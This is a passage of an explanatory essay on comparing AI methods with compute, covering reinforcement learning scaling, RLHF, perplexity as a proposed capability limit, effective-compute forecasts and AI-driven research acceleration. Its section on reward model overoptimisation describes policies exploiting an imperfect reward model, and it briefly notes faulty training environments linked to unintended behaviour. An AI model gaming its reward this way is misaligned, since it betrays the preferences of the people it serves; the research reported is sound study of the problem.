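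Ord agreed, and suggested that longer answers could explain part of the fall. While DeepSeek trained R1, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. Reinforcement learning compute would then have to grow with the square of pre-training compute to produce the same gain. The commenter guessed that the true exponent would be between 1.5 and 2 once developers had better training data. Matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would then take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, instead of a million.

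Epoch AI used a comparison of two algorithms by Khatri and colleagues to show that better algorithms can improve the slope. The newer algorithm, ScaleRL, has a higher ceiling and is faster than the older one, which became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The comparison is good evidence that Ord's figures for o1 and o3 need not apply to later models, but it does not show what slope the largest developers now get.

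Newer results don't settle whether the curve eventually levels off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and fitted two curves to its scores, one that levels off and one that rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The version trained only on maths stayed closer to the curve that keeps rising, while the version trained on maths and programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for maths and less so for programming and planning. Nearly doubling the compute is a short test for an argument about increases of 10,000 times or more.

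Another objection to Ord is that reinforcement learning lets models do things they could not have done before with any amount of extra thinking. Data from Cheng and colleagues, who gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem before and after training, partly test this claim. On most maths tests, the trained model solved more problems than the original with one attempt but fewer within 1,024. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Even that gain may not reflect new abilities, since training could have made a rare existing strategy more common.

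A shortage of suitable tasks may limit reinforcement learning before the gains from each doubling of compute shrink. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicted steady gains per doubling for at least another 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, but reported that AI companies were short of useful training environments, which are the tasks a model practises on and the automatic checks of its work. If people have to build these environments by hand, their work does not multiply the value of compute as a better algorithm does.

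## Improvements that more compute does not reproduce

The four-step procedure for a compute-equivalent gain assumes that the old method would match the new one with enough compute. This is plausible on HellaSwag, because larger GPT-3 models score higher. On other tests, nobody knows of any amount of compute that would be enough. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* therefore puts RLHF, DPO, long reasoning, tools and multimodality (working with images or sound as well as text) in a separate category of changes that matter but are hard to express as efficiency. The conversion fails for different reasons in different cases, and sometimes only partly.

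### When a larger base model does no better

Pre-training teaches a model to predict what people wrote, whether or not it is true. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested whether models repeat popular misconceptions, with questions such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million, presumably because it had learned the misconceptions better.

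If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the gain from a new method is

gain = 10^(points gained ÷ points from ten times the compute)

For a hypothetical method that adds 20 points, the result depends almost entirely on the second number:

| Effect of ten times the compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| +10 points | 100× |
| +5 points | 10,000× |
| +1 point | 10²⁰× |
| none | undefined |
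| −5 points | 0.0001× |

The method is equally good in every row. In the third row, the multiple is already far beyond any feasible training run, and in the last row the formula gives a 10,000-fold loss for an improvement. Some of InstructGPT's largest gains, in truthfulness and summarization, were on tests like these, where GPT-3 improved little with size.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and that RLHF then brought a large improvement. But a flat or falling trend can turn upward with more compute. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse. The largest PaLM model had used about five times as much compute as any model in the earlier tests. On six of the tasks, performance fell with size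 and then rose again. A gain can therefore be called undefined only for the range of compute tested so far.

RLHF succeeds on tests such as TruthfulQA because it changes what the model is trained to do. A faster chip makes it cheaper to train the model on the original objective of predicting text, which includes learning to repeat the misconceptions that TruthfulQA covers.

### Information about what people want

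RLHF also gives the model information that its training text may not contain. A model can learn a lot from web pages about what people like in general, but not which of two particular answers a company's customers would find more useful. Each choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so the 200,000 choices in Asghari and colleagues' baseline contain at most 25 kilobytes, about the size of a small image file. No amount of extra computing on the old text is guaranteed to recover that information.

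Larger models can nevertheless be trained with fewer human labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, replaced human judgements of harmlessness with those of a language model, which compared pairs of answers against a short list of written principles. It still used human judgements of helpfulness. Compute spent on pre-training had reduced the need for labels because the model already had most of the knowledge it needed to apply the principles, but people had to decide what the principles were.

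### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

When the reward model is wrong about what people want, more compute can make the answers worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

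The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas. The first is for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and submits the one that the reward model scores highest. The second is for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

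R is the improvement in the gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α ÷ (2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α ÷ β − 1) for reinforcement learning, and neither formula includes chip speed.

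Best-of-n shows the role of compute most directly, because n answers take n times as much computing as one, and the divergence is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. In this invented example, α is 1 for both reward models, and β is 0.25 for the first and 0.20 for a more accurate one:

| Answers per prompt | Quality with the first reward model | Quality with the better reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
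| 147 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,470 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 14,700 | 0.78 | 1.21 |

A developer using the first reward model gets the best result with 147 answers. A chip ten times as fast would generate them in a tenth of the time, but using it to generate 1,470 would give a worse result. The better reward model's advantage can be expressed as a compute multiplier only at low quality. It reaches 0.98 with 15 answers, while the first needs about 48, so the multiplier is about 3. Above 1.00, the first reward model cannot match it with any number of answers. Khatri and colleagues found the same difference between speed and ceiling in reinforcement learning on maths problems.

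Compute can still raise the peak if the developer uses it for the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more labels both improved results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A drift penalty like the one described earlier limited how far the model moved, much like stopping early, but did not improve the gold score at a given amount of drift.

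The gold standard in this experiment was a model, and a small reward model may not differ from a larger one in the same ways it differs from people. But Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall with human judges in their 2020 summarisation experiment. After enough optimisation, their reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Later studies confirmed the pattern and found ways to delay it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest. This practically eliminated the decline in best-of-n sampling, and also in reinforcement learning when they added a small drift penalty. But *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, found that combining reward models reduced the problem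 without removing it, because all the models sometimes made the same mistake.

Removing the reward model does not help either. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also get worse with too much optimisation, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data. New human labels on the current model's answers address the cause more directly, since people can mark down answers the reward model wrongly favours. Asghari and colleagues' online method collects new labels in this way, although only from a simulated rater.

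### Tools and long tasks

Some methods give a model access to information that it could not have learned from its training text. A base model whose training text ends months ago cannot report yesterday's exchange rate, however large it is, but a small model with a web browser can look it up. A calculator is different, because larger models get better at arithmetic without one, and a forecaster can estimate how much larger a model would have to be to match one that has a calculator.

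Davidson and colleagues argue that such methods are still comparable to compute, and much of their evidence supports this. WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a browser and cite its sources, had a gain of more than 13 on a question-answering benchmark. LATS, an agent that writes and revises programs over many steps, had a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, though it took about 80 times as much compute to run. In both cases a model with the method beat a much larger one without it. Someone who cares only about that benchmark could get the same result by using the method or by training the larger model.

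This works when the benchmark contains questions that the plain model can sometimes answer, and when larger models answer more of them. It therefore works for facts that appear in the training text and for short programs. Davidson and colleagues could not calculate a gain for two other methods, tree of thoughts and Parsel, because nobody had tested them on enough models of different sizes, but both probably produce one. Tree of thoughts uses a program to search through possible lines of reasoning. Parsel splits a programming task into small functions and tests combinations of them, and its pass rate was 75% higher than that of simply sampling programs from a model.

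Davidson and colleagues also note that many of these methods work only in large enough models. Compute and those methods are complements, so a developer who has too little of one cannot make up for it with the other.

Converting training gains into equivalent compute is especially unstable for long tasks. If an agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it finishes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 37% of the time. A small gain per step can therefore look like a new ability on long tasks and a modest improvement on short ones. The GPT-4 base model completed a few of METR's agent tasks, so a base model can attempt some of this work when other software guides it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in how well o1, o3 and GPT-5 pursue goals over many steps,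 as in software engineering.

### New abilities, or old ones drawn out

Whether more compute can replace reinforcement learning depends partly on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued in 2025 that it mostly does not. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on maths, programming and questions about images. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right (pass@k). The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually solved more.

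If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 10.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the base model averages 96% and the trained model 50%. Training has made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve, but has removed its rare successes on the other.

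In this example, more compute can replace some of the benefit of training. On the first problem, the base model needs about four attempts to match the trained model's 60% chance of success with one. A chip that generates four times as many answers for the same money would make up that difference, provided that something picks out the correct answer. This is easy for a maths problem with a known answer. For an explanation or a poem, a person or a reward model has to choose, and using an imperfect reward model to choose among ever more answers again leads to over-optimisation.

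In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed in every attempt. The improvement was greatest where the starting model had been weakest. On some maths tests where the starting model already did well, pass@k stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, so the experiment does not show what reinforcement learning adds to a plain base model.

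Another reply is that the measure counts lucky guesses as successes. The answers in AIME, a maths competition that both sides use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if the reasoning was also right, and on that measure the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts. They used another language model to check the reasoning, and that model makes errors too.

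In more recent results from Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning reduced the number of maths problems solved within 1,024 attempts but increased the number of planning tasks solved, which fits both sides. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to draw out existing abilities where the base model is already strong, and to extend them where it is weak and training continues for long enough. The boundary between drawing out an ability and extending it is hard to locate. A base model that succeeds once in a million attempts has the ability in principle, but a developer would in practice treat it as absent. These experiments also used rewards that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about human feedback.

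### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, how to measure a model's capability became a policy question. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested measuring those steps by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity is the exponential of the pre-training loss, so both rank models in the same order.

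Pachocki regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, very large amounts of data. The figures he released give this some support. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

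Besides the effects of RLHF, pre-training loss misses those of reasoning, since letting a model think before it answers does not lower its perplexity, as OpenAI itself acknowledges. Measuring the loss of the finished model instead would make matters worse. Suppose that half the replies to some question on the web are polite and half are rude. A base model that gives each a probability of 50% has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. After RLHF the model gives the polite reply 99% of the time, and its average loss on the same web text is

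−(½ × ln 0.99 + ½ × ln 0.01) ≈ 2.31

People prefer the second model, but it is much worse at predicting what people write. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows a related effect. The base model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much poorer after post-training.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but considers it a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence combines OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score calculated from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

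| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

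The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is equivalent to no extra compute when measured by loss, but to a great deal when measured by the capability score. GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4o took about as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI has not disclosed, then ten times the compute added at most 10 points, since GPT-4.5 probably had better methods too. At 10 points for each factor of ten, o1's lead of 15.5 points over GPT-4o is equivalent to about 35 times the compute, and o3's lead of 22 points to about 160 times. The figure for o1 is within the range of 1 to 100 that Ho and Berg estimated for reasoning models. A forecaster can therefore convert this improvement into compute, but only with a measure that reflects it, such as the capability score.

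凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Kaplan's reply, describes two further objections. Developers could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

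OpenAI's history shows how much progress a limit based on loss could miss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It infers that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that during the same period, in April 2024, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast. The loss began to fall quickly only in 2026.

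The comparison between models is inexact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, partly because OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models train more heavily on code.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested how much progress loss leaves out, using 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each base model on text from after its training, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and fitted

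capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × years

The last term is the improvement at a fixed perplexity. It was 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best scores among such models rose. Using code instead of web text made little difference, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's choice of test data.

The 52% covers every kind of improvement that base-model perplexity does not capture, and many of these models learned partly from the output of stronger ones, so it does not measure the effect of RLHF alone. It also describes developers who were free to lower their models' loss. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply to the leading closed models, especially under a limit that left post-training and longer thinking as the only ways to improve. Developers might then make faster progress in post-training because they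 would put more people and chips into it, or slower progress because they could no longer apply it to better base models.

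## What the comparison can and cannot support in forecasts

Once a forecaster expresses better methods as a multiple of compute, spending, hardware and methods can all be measured in the same unit. Their yearly growth factors multiply, so the logarithms of those factors add. Forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and a tripling is about half of one.

### Adding up the orders of magnitude

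Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year and that methods become three times as efficient. If compute grows 4.5-fold and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, spending has to supply the remaining factor of 3. Over four years the sum is:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
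| Spending | 3.0× | 0.48 | 1.92 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Methods | 3.0× | 0.48 | 1.91 |
| Effective compute | 13.5× | 1.13 | 4.52 |

Effective compute grows about 33,000-fold. The spending row is a remainder, so it also includes longer training runs and changes in utilisation. The figure for methods comes from a study of pre-training and does not cover RLHF. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a similar total of about 15× a year.

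Hardware contributes least to this sum, and its rate is the best known. Epoch AI's 90% interval for hardware is 36% to 66% a year, and the two ends differ by only a third of an order of magnitude after four years. The forecast depends far more on methods, for which Anson Ho gave an interval of 2× to 50× a year in Epoch AI's February post. With the compute rows unchanged, that interval gives four-year totals from 3.8 to 9.4 orders of magnitude.

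Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of this kind in Situational Awareness. He estimated that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and that better methods added another 1 to 2. He expected compute and methods together to add 3 to 6 more in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5. His trend rates of half an order of magnitude a year each for compute and methods give only 4, so his best guess depends on some acceleration. He expected a similar total gain to bring a similar jump in ability. He compared the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, and he expected the next jump, with further "unhobbling" gains on top, to produce models that could do an AI researcher's job.

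At Anthropic, at least, compute has grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. He estimated that GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and thought an increase of two more orders of magnitude was very likely by the end of 2027. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, at most 2.5 to 12.5 times his estimate for GPT-4. Other developers may have trained larger models, and a year remains. But Anthropic's models are far more capable than GPT-4, which suggests that better methods, including post-training, contributed more of the progress than his equal split implied.

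In her biological-anchors model, Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of the time. She then projected when better methods, cheaper hardware and larger budgets would make such a training run affordable. Her original median forecast was around 2050. According to Epoch AI, the writer Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated progress in methods. She had lowered her estimate of that progress partly because measured gains might be concentrated on tasks that are easy to measure.

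In a simplified version of such a model,

years to wait = gap ÷ growth per year

with both in orders of magnitude. Suppose the gap is 8 and affordable compute doubles every year, which adds 0.30. If better methods halve the requirement every two and a half years, they add 0.12, and the wait is 19 years. If methods improve threefold a year, they add 0.48, and the wait is about 10 years.

### A jump in level is not a rate of growth

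Adopting RLHF shortens the gap but does not change how fast a developer crosses it afterwards. If the gap is G, the one-time gain is J and yearly growth is g, the formula becomes

years to wait = (G − J) ÷ g

The table uses the faster growth rate from the last example, 0.78 orders of magnitude a year. The factor of 100 for RLHF is only an illustration, because the true value depends heavily on the task.

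| Treatment of RLHF | Wait if the gap is 8 | Wait if the gap is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No gain | 10.3 years | 20.6 years |
| One gain of 100× | 7.7 years | 18.0 years |
| A gain of 100× every four years | 6.3 years | 12.5 years |

The single gain brings the date forward by 2.6 years, however large the gap is. The recurring gain brings it forward by 4 years in one column and 8 in the other. A forecaster who mistakes a single gain for a recurring one therefore makes a larger error when the forecast date is further away.

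Developers can adopt RLHF only once, but they may keep finding other methods of similar value. Aschenbrenner argues that individual discoveries look random while the long-run trend in efficiency is a straight line. Since RLHF, developers have added step-by-step reasoning, tools and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. If they found one improvement worth 10× every two years, and the gains multiplied, post-training would improve by 3.2× a year. To support such a rate, a forecaster would need the sizes and dates of many improvements, and evidence that their gains don't overlap. Gains from better Transformer components overlap a good deal, and Aschenbrenner thinks the gains from methods like RLHF, which he calls "unhobbling", are probably finite.

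Hardware trends also include one-time gains. In an addendum to his forecast, Aschenbrenner expects little further improvement from AI-specific chip designs and lower-precision number formats after this decade. Companies have gone from spending a million dollars on a model to planning clusters that cost $100 billion or more, but once budgets reach about a trillion dollars, he expects them to grow only as fast as the economy, at around 2% a year.

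Aschenbrenner's figures imply a sharp slowdown. Growth of 2% a year adds less than 0.01 orders of magnitude annually, and Moore's law, which he puts at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, adds 0.10 to 0.15 a year. At those combined rates, training compute would take six to nine years to grow tenfold, compared with about a year and a half when it grows 4.5-fold a year. He concludes that if AI does not reach human level within the next five to ten years, it may take much longer. Hardware is still more likely than RLHF to follow a stable trend, because manufacturers have replaced one generation of chips with a better one for decades, whereas the switch from no RLHF to RLHF is a single event.

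### How quickly a gain spreads

A developer can apply RLHF to a model it already has, on chips it already owns. For the largest InstructGPT model, this took about 2% as much compute as pre-training. Companies take time to install better chips, so a forecast should add the benefit of those chips gradually.

Some methods spread more slowly than RLHF. A new model design usually requires a new pre-training run, and a developer can keep a method secret. Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to make laboratories' methods diverge, with some laboratories getting stuck while others moved ahead. But DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Epoch AI attributes this to rapid progress in methods, perhaps with a good deal of distillation.

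Because methods can spread so quickly, delaying one has a different effect from delaying the construction of chips. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and a post-training method is worth a factor of 100. Developers either adopt it at once or wait two years:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted at once | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adopted in year 2 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

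Both rows end at the same level, but in the second row effective compute rises 1,000-fold in one year. Until then the models have abilities that nobody has drawn out, which people in AI safety call an overhang. If the world stopped building chips for two years, effective compute would not jump like this when production resumed, because the factories would still have to make the missing chips.

### The dispute over withholding RLHF

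Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, used the overhang to defend that work. Critics in the AI safety community had argued that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake. He also thought other developers would eventually have adopted RLHF, and that most useful safety research would happen when models were closer to being dangerous, which would make extra time later more valuable than extra time early on.

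The AI safety company Conjecture replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. As an example, it said that a small circle of hobbyists knew about chain-of-thought prompting for a few years before AI companies began training models to reason that way, and that this delay slowed progress considerably. Conjecture also doubted that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, because few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. It added that nobody could tell in advance which capabilities were safe to release, and that a small early advance on an exponential curve has large effects later.

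Commenters disputed several of these points. One replied that chain-of-thought prompting had spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, so its earlier obscurity had cost almost nothing. Another objected to the argument about exponential growth. If capability grows exponentially at rate g and an improvement multiplies it by m, every later milestone arrives earlier by

ln m ÷ g

The time saved is the same for a milestone next year as for one in twenty years, although the absolute gap between the two curves keeps widening, as Conjecture's graph showed.

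A commenter who defended Christiano's argument roughly estimated that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, since investment, chips and training researchers also take time. The world would lose a year of the early period and gain half a year of the late one, which would balance out if a late year is worth twice as much for safety as an early one. The commenter thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance by then, though less harmful than it looked, and that holding back methods such as RLHF was a particularly poor way to seek delay because they are fairly obvious and quick to add later.

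As a critic in the same discussion pointed out, the argument holds only if developers are almost certain to close the overhang at some point and closing it early does not attract extra money or talent. If an overhang were the only thing delaying dangerous AI, closing it would bring the danger closer.

The second condition is the weaker one for RLHF, because ChatGPT attracted a lot of investment. In the table above, suppose that early adoption attracts enough investment to raise growth from 10× to 12× a year for two years. Effective compute then reaches 14,400 in year 2, compared with 10,000 if developers wait. Waiting would therefore delay every later milestone by about two months and make progress more abrupt.

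People disagreed about how much RLHF had increased investment in AI. One critic estimated that ChatGPT brought in about $10 billion of additional investment and gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano gave more weight to OpenAI's decisions to train the model as a conversational assistant and to make it easy for many more people to use. Christiano thought that training it on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Neither side could measure what would have happened without RLHF. But if better methods attract investment, the spending and methods rows in a forecast are not independent, and a forecaster who varies one while holding the other fixed will underestimate the combined change.

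### Methods that depend on compute

Hardware also affects progress in methods, because some methods, such as RLHF, are hard to discover or useless without large computers. In mid-2017, before the Transformer, Christiano tried a prototype of RLHF on LSTM language models, and it did not look promising enough to scale up. Epoch AI suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on models like GPT-2, even though the ideas already existed or could have. This is consistent with Anthropic's experiments, in which RLHF made small models worse on benchmarks and large ones better.

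Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work at scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good in small runs and failed in large ones. A forecaster who assumes slower growth in chips should therefore expect slower progress in methods too.

Forethought considers what this means for a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict AI research, because methods that improve threefold a year would otherwise weaken the cap. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would be equivalent to a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the original methods. If most past progress came from methods that help only as compute grows, progress under a cap would be slower. At 1.5× a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for small pre-training runs, the same run would be equivalent to only 7.6 ×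 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap would then weaken more slowly than its designers expected, and restricting research would matter less.

The opposite policy, in which governments let compute grow but try to slow progress in methods, would be harder to carry out. Forethought points to *AI 2040*, a proposal of this kind that would raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. An improvement whose value grows with compute becomes easier to notice in larger runs. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because at current scales it might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM.

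### Can AI improve its own methods on fixed hardware?

The link between methods and compute matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. Better AI would find better methods, which would produce still better AI, and none of this would have to wait for new chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop. They ask when it would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which capabilities grow faster and faster although the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. In their main calculation the answer is yes if

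a × r × c > 1

Here, a is the return to research, or how fast methods improve relative to growth in research effort. The term r is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

They set a to 1, because methods and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and c to 6.5. The threshold for r is then 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. If a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15%, methods also improve by about 15%, which is just enough to add another point. With a smaller increase, each gain is smaller than the last.

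To estimate the actual value of r, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and

4^(1 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.09

so each point was worth about 9%, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. But they also expect r to be rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

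The conclusion depends on the disputed rate at which methods improve. If research inputs still triple each year, other published rates move the threshold a long way:

| Improvement in methods per year | Return to research, a | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (small pre-training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3× (used in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× (Ho's guess for all training) | 2.1 | 7% |

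At 10× a year, an r of 9% would be enough. Epoch AI accepts that a faster rate makes runaway progress look more likely, but warns that these calculations attribute gains from growing compute to researchers. If compute is fixed, a lower return to research, such as the one in the table's first row, may be the right one, and the required r could be several times the estimated 9%.

The value of c also depends on the comparison between methods and hardware. Cunningham and colleagues take it from how capability rises with training compute, then assume that better methods raise capability in the same way. They acknowledge that this assumption fails if the value of methods depends on scale. In their extreme example, better methods help only when there is enough compute to exploit them, so automated researchers could invent excellent methods but have no computer large enough for those methods to help.

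They counter that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A laboratory with fixed hardware would look for methods that make better use of small runs, and AI researchers told to improve themselves on a fixed set of chips might find many. The evidence for this so far is limited. University researchers have had strong reasons to look for such methods, yet progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP over a decade was only about 20-fold. But they had much less money and fewer people than the leading companies, and no automated researchers.

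Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide in either direction. If larger training runs open up new kinds of improvement, stopping at 10³² FLOP might leave many more improvements to find than stopping at 10²⁷ would. In that case, compute growth before a freeze would speed up progress during it.

### Better data as a way around the limit

Better training data could weaken the limit, because developers can improve the data without larger training runs. Epoch AI raises the possibility that AI systems could accelerate their own progress just by building better reinforcement learning environments. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish filtering web text, which looks like a one-time gain, from creating post-training data, which developers can keep doing and AI systems could help with.

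There are two reasons for caution. First, the value of better data may depend on scale, as it does for filtering. Second, the practice tasks best suited to automation are those that a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow, easily checked skills than in broad abilities in the near term. AI might become very good at optimising training code but improve slowly at work that needs human judgement, which is the work RLHF addresses.

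An acceleration could also stop partway. If training needs two processes whose costs add up, overall efficiency is

A = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ A₁ + 1 ÷ A₂)

Suppose both processes start at 2, which makes A equal to 1. If AI improves the second process tenfold, A rises to 1.8. A thousandfold improvement raises A only to 2, because the first process limits it, just as data loading and other fixed work limit how much a faster chip can speed up an RLHF run. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

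An experiment by METR gives some evidence of diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept making gains at about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' results came from a single run, and newer agents may do better.

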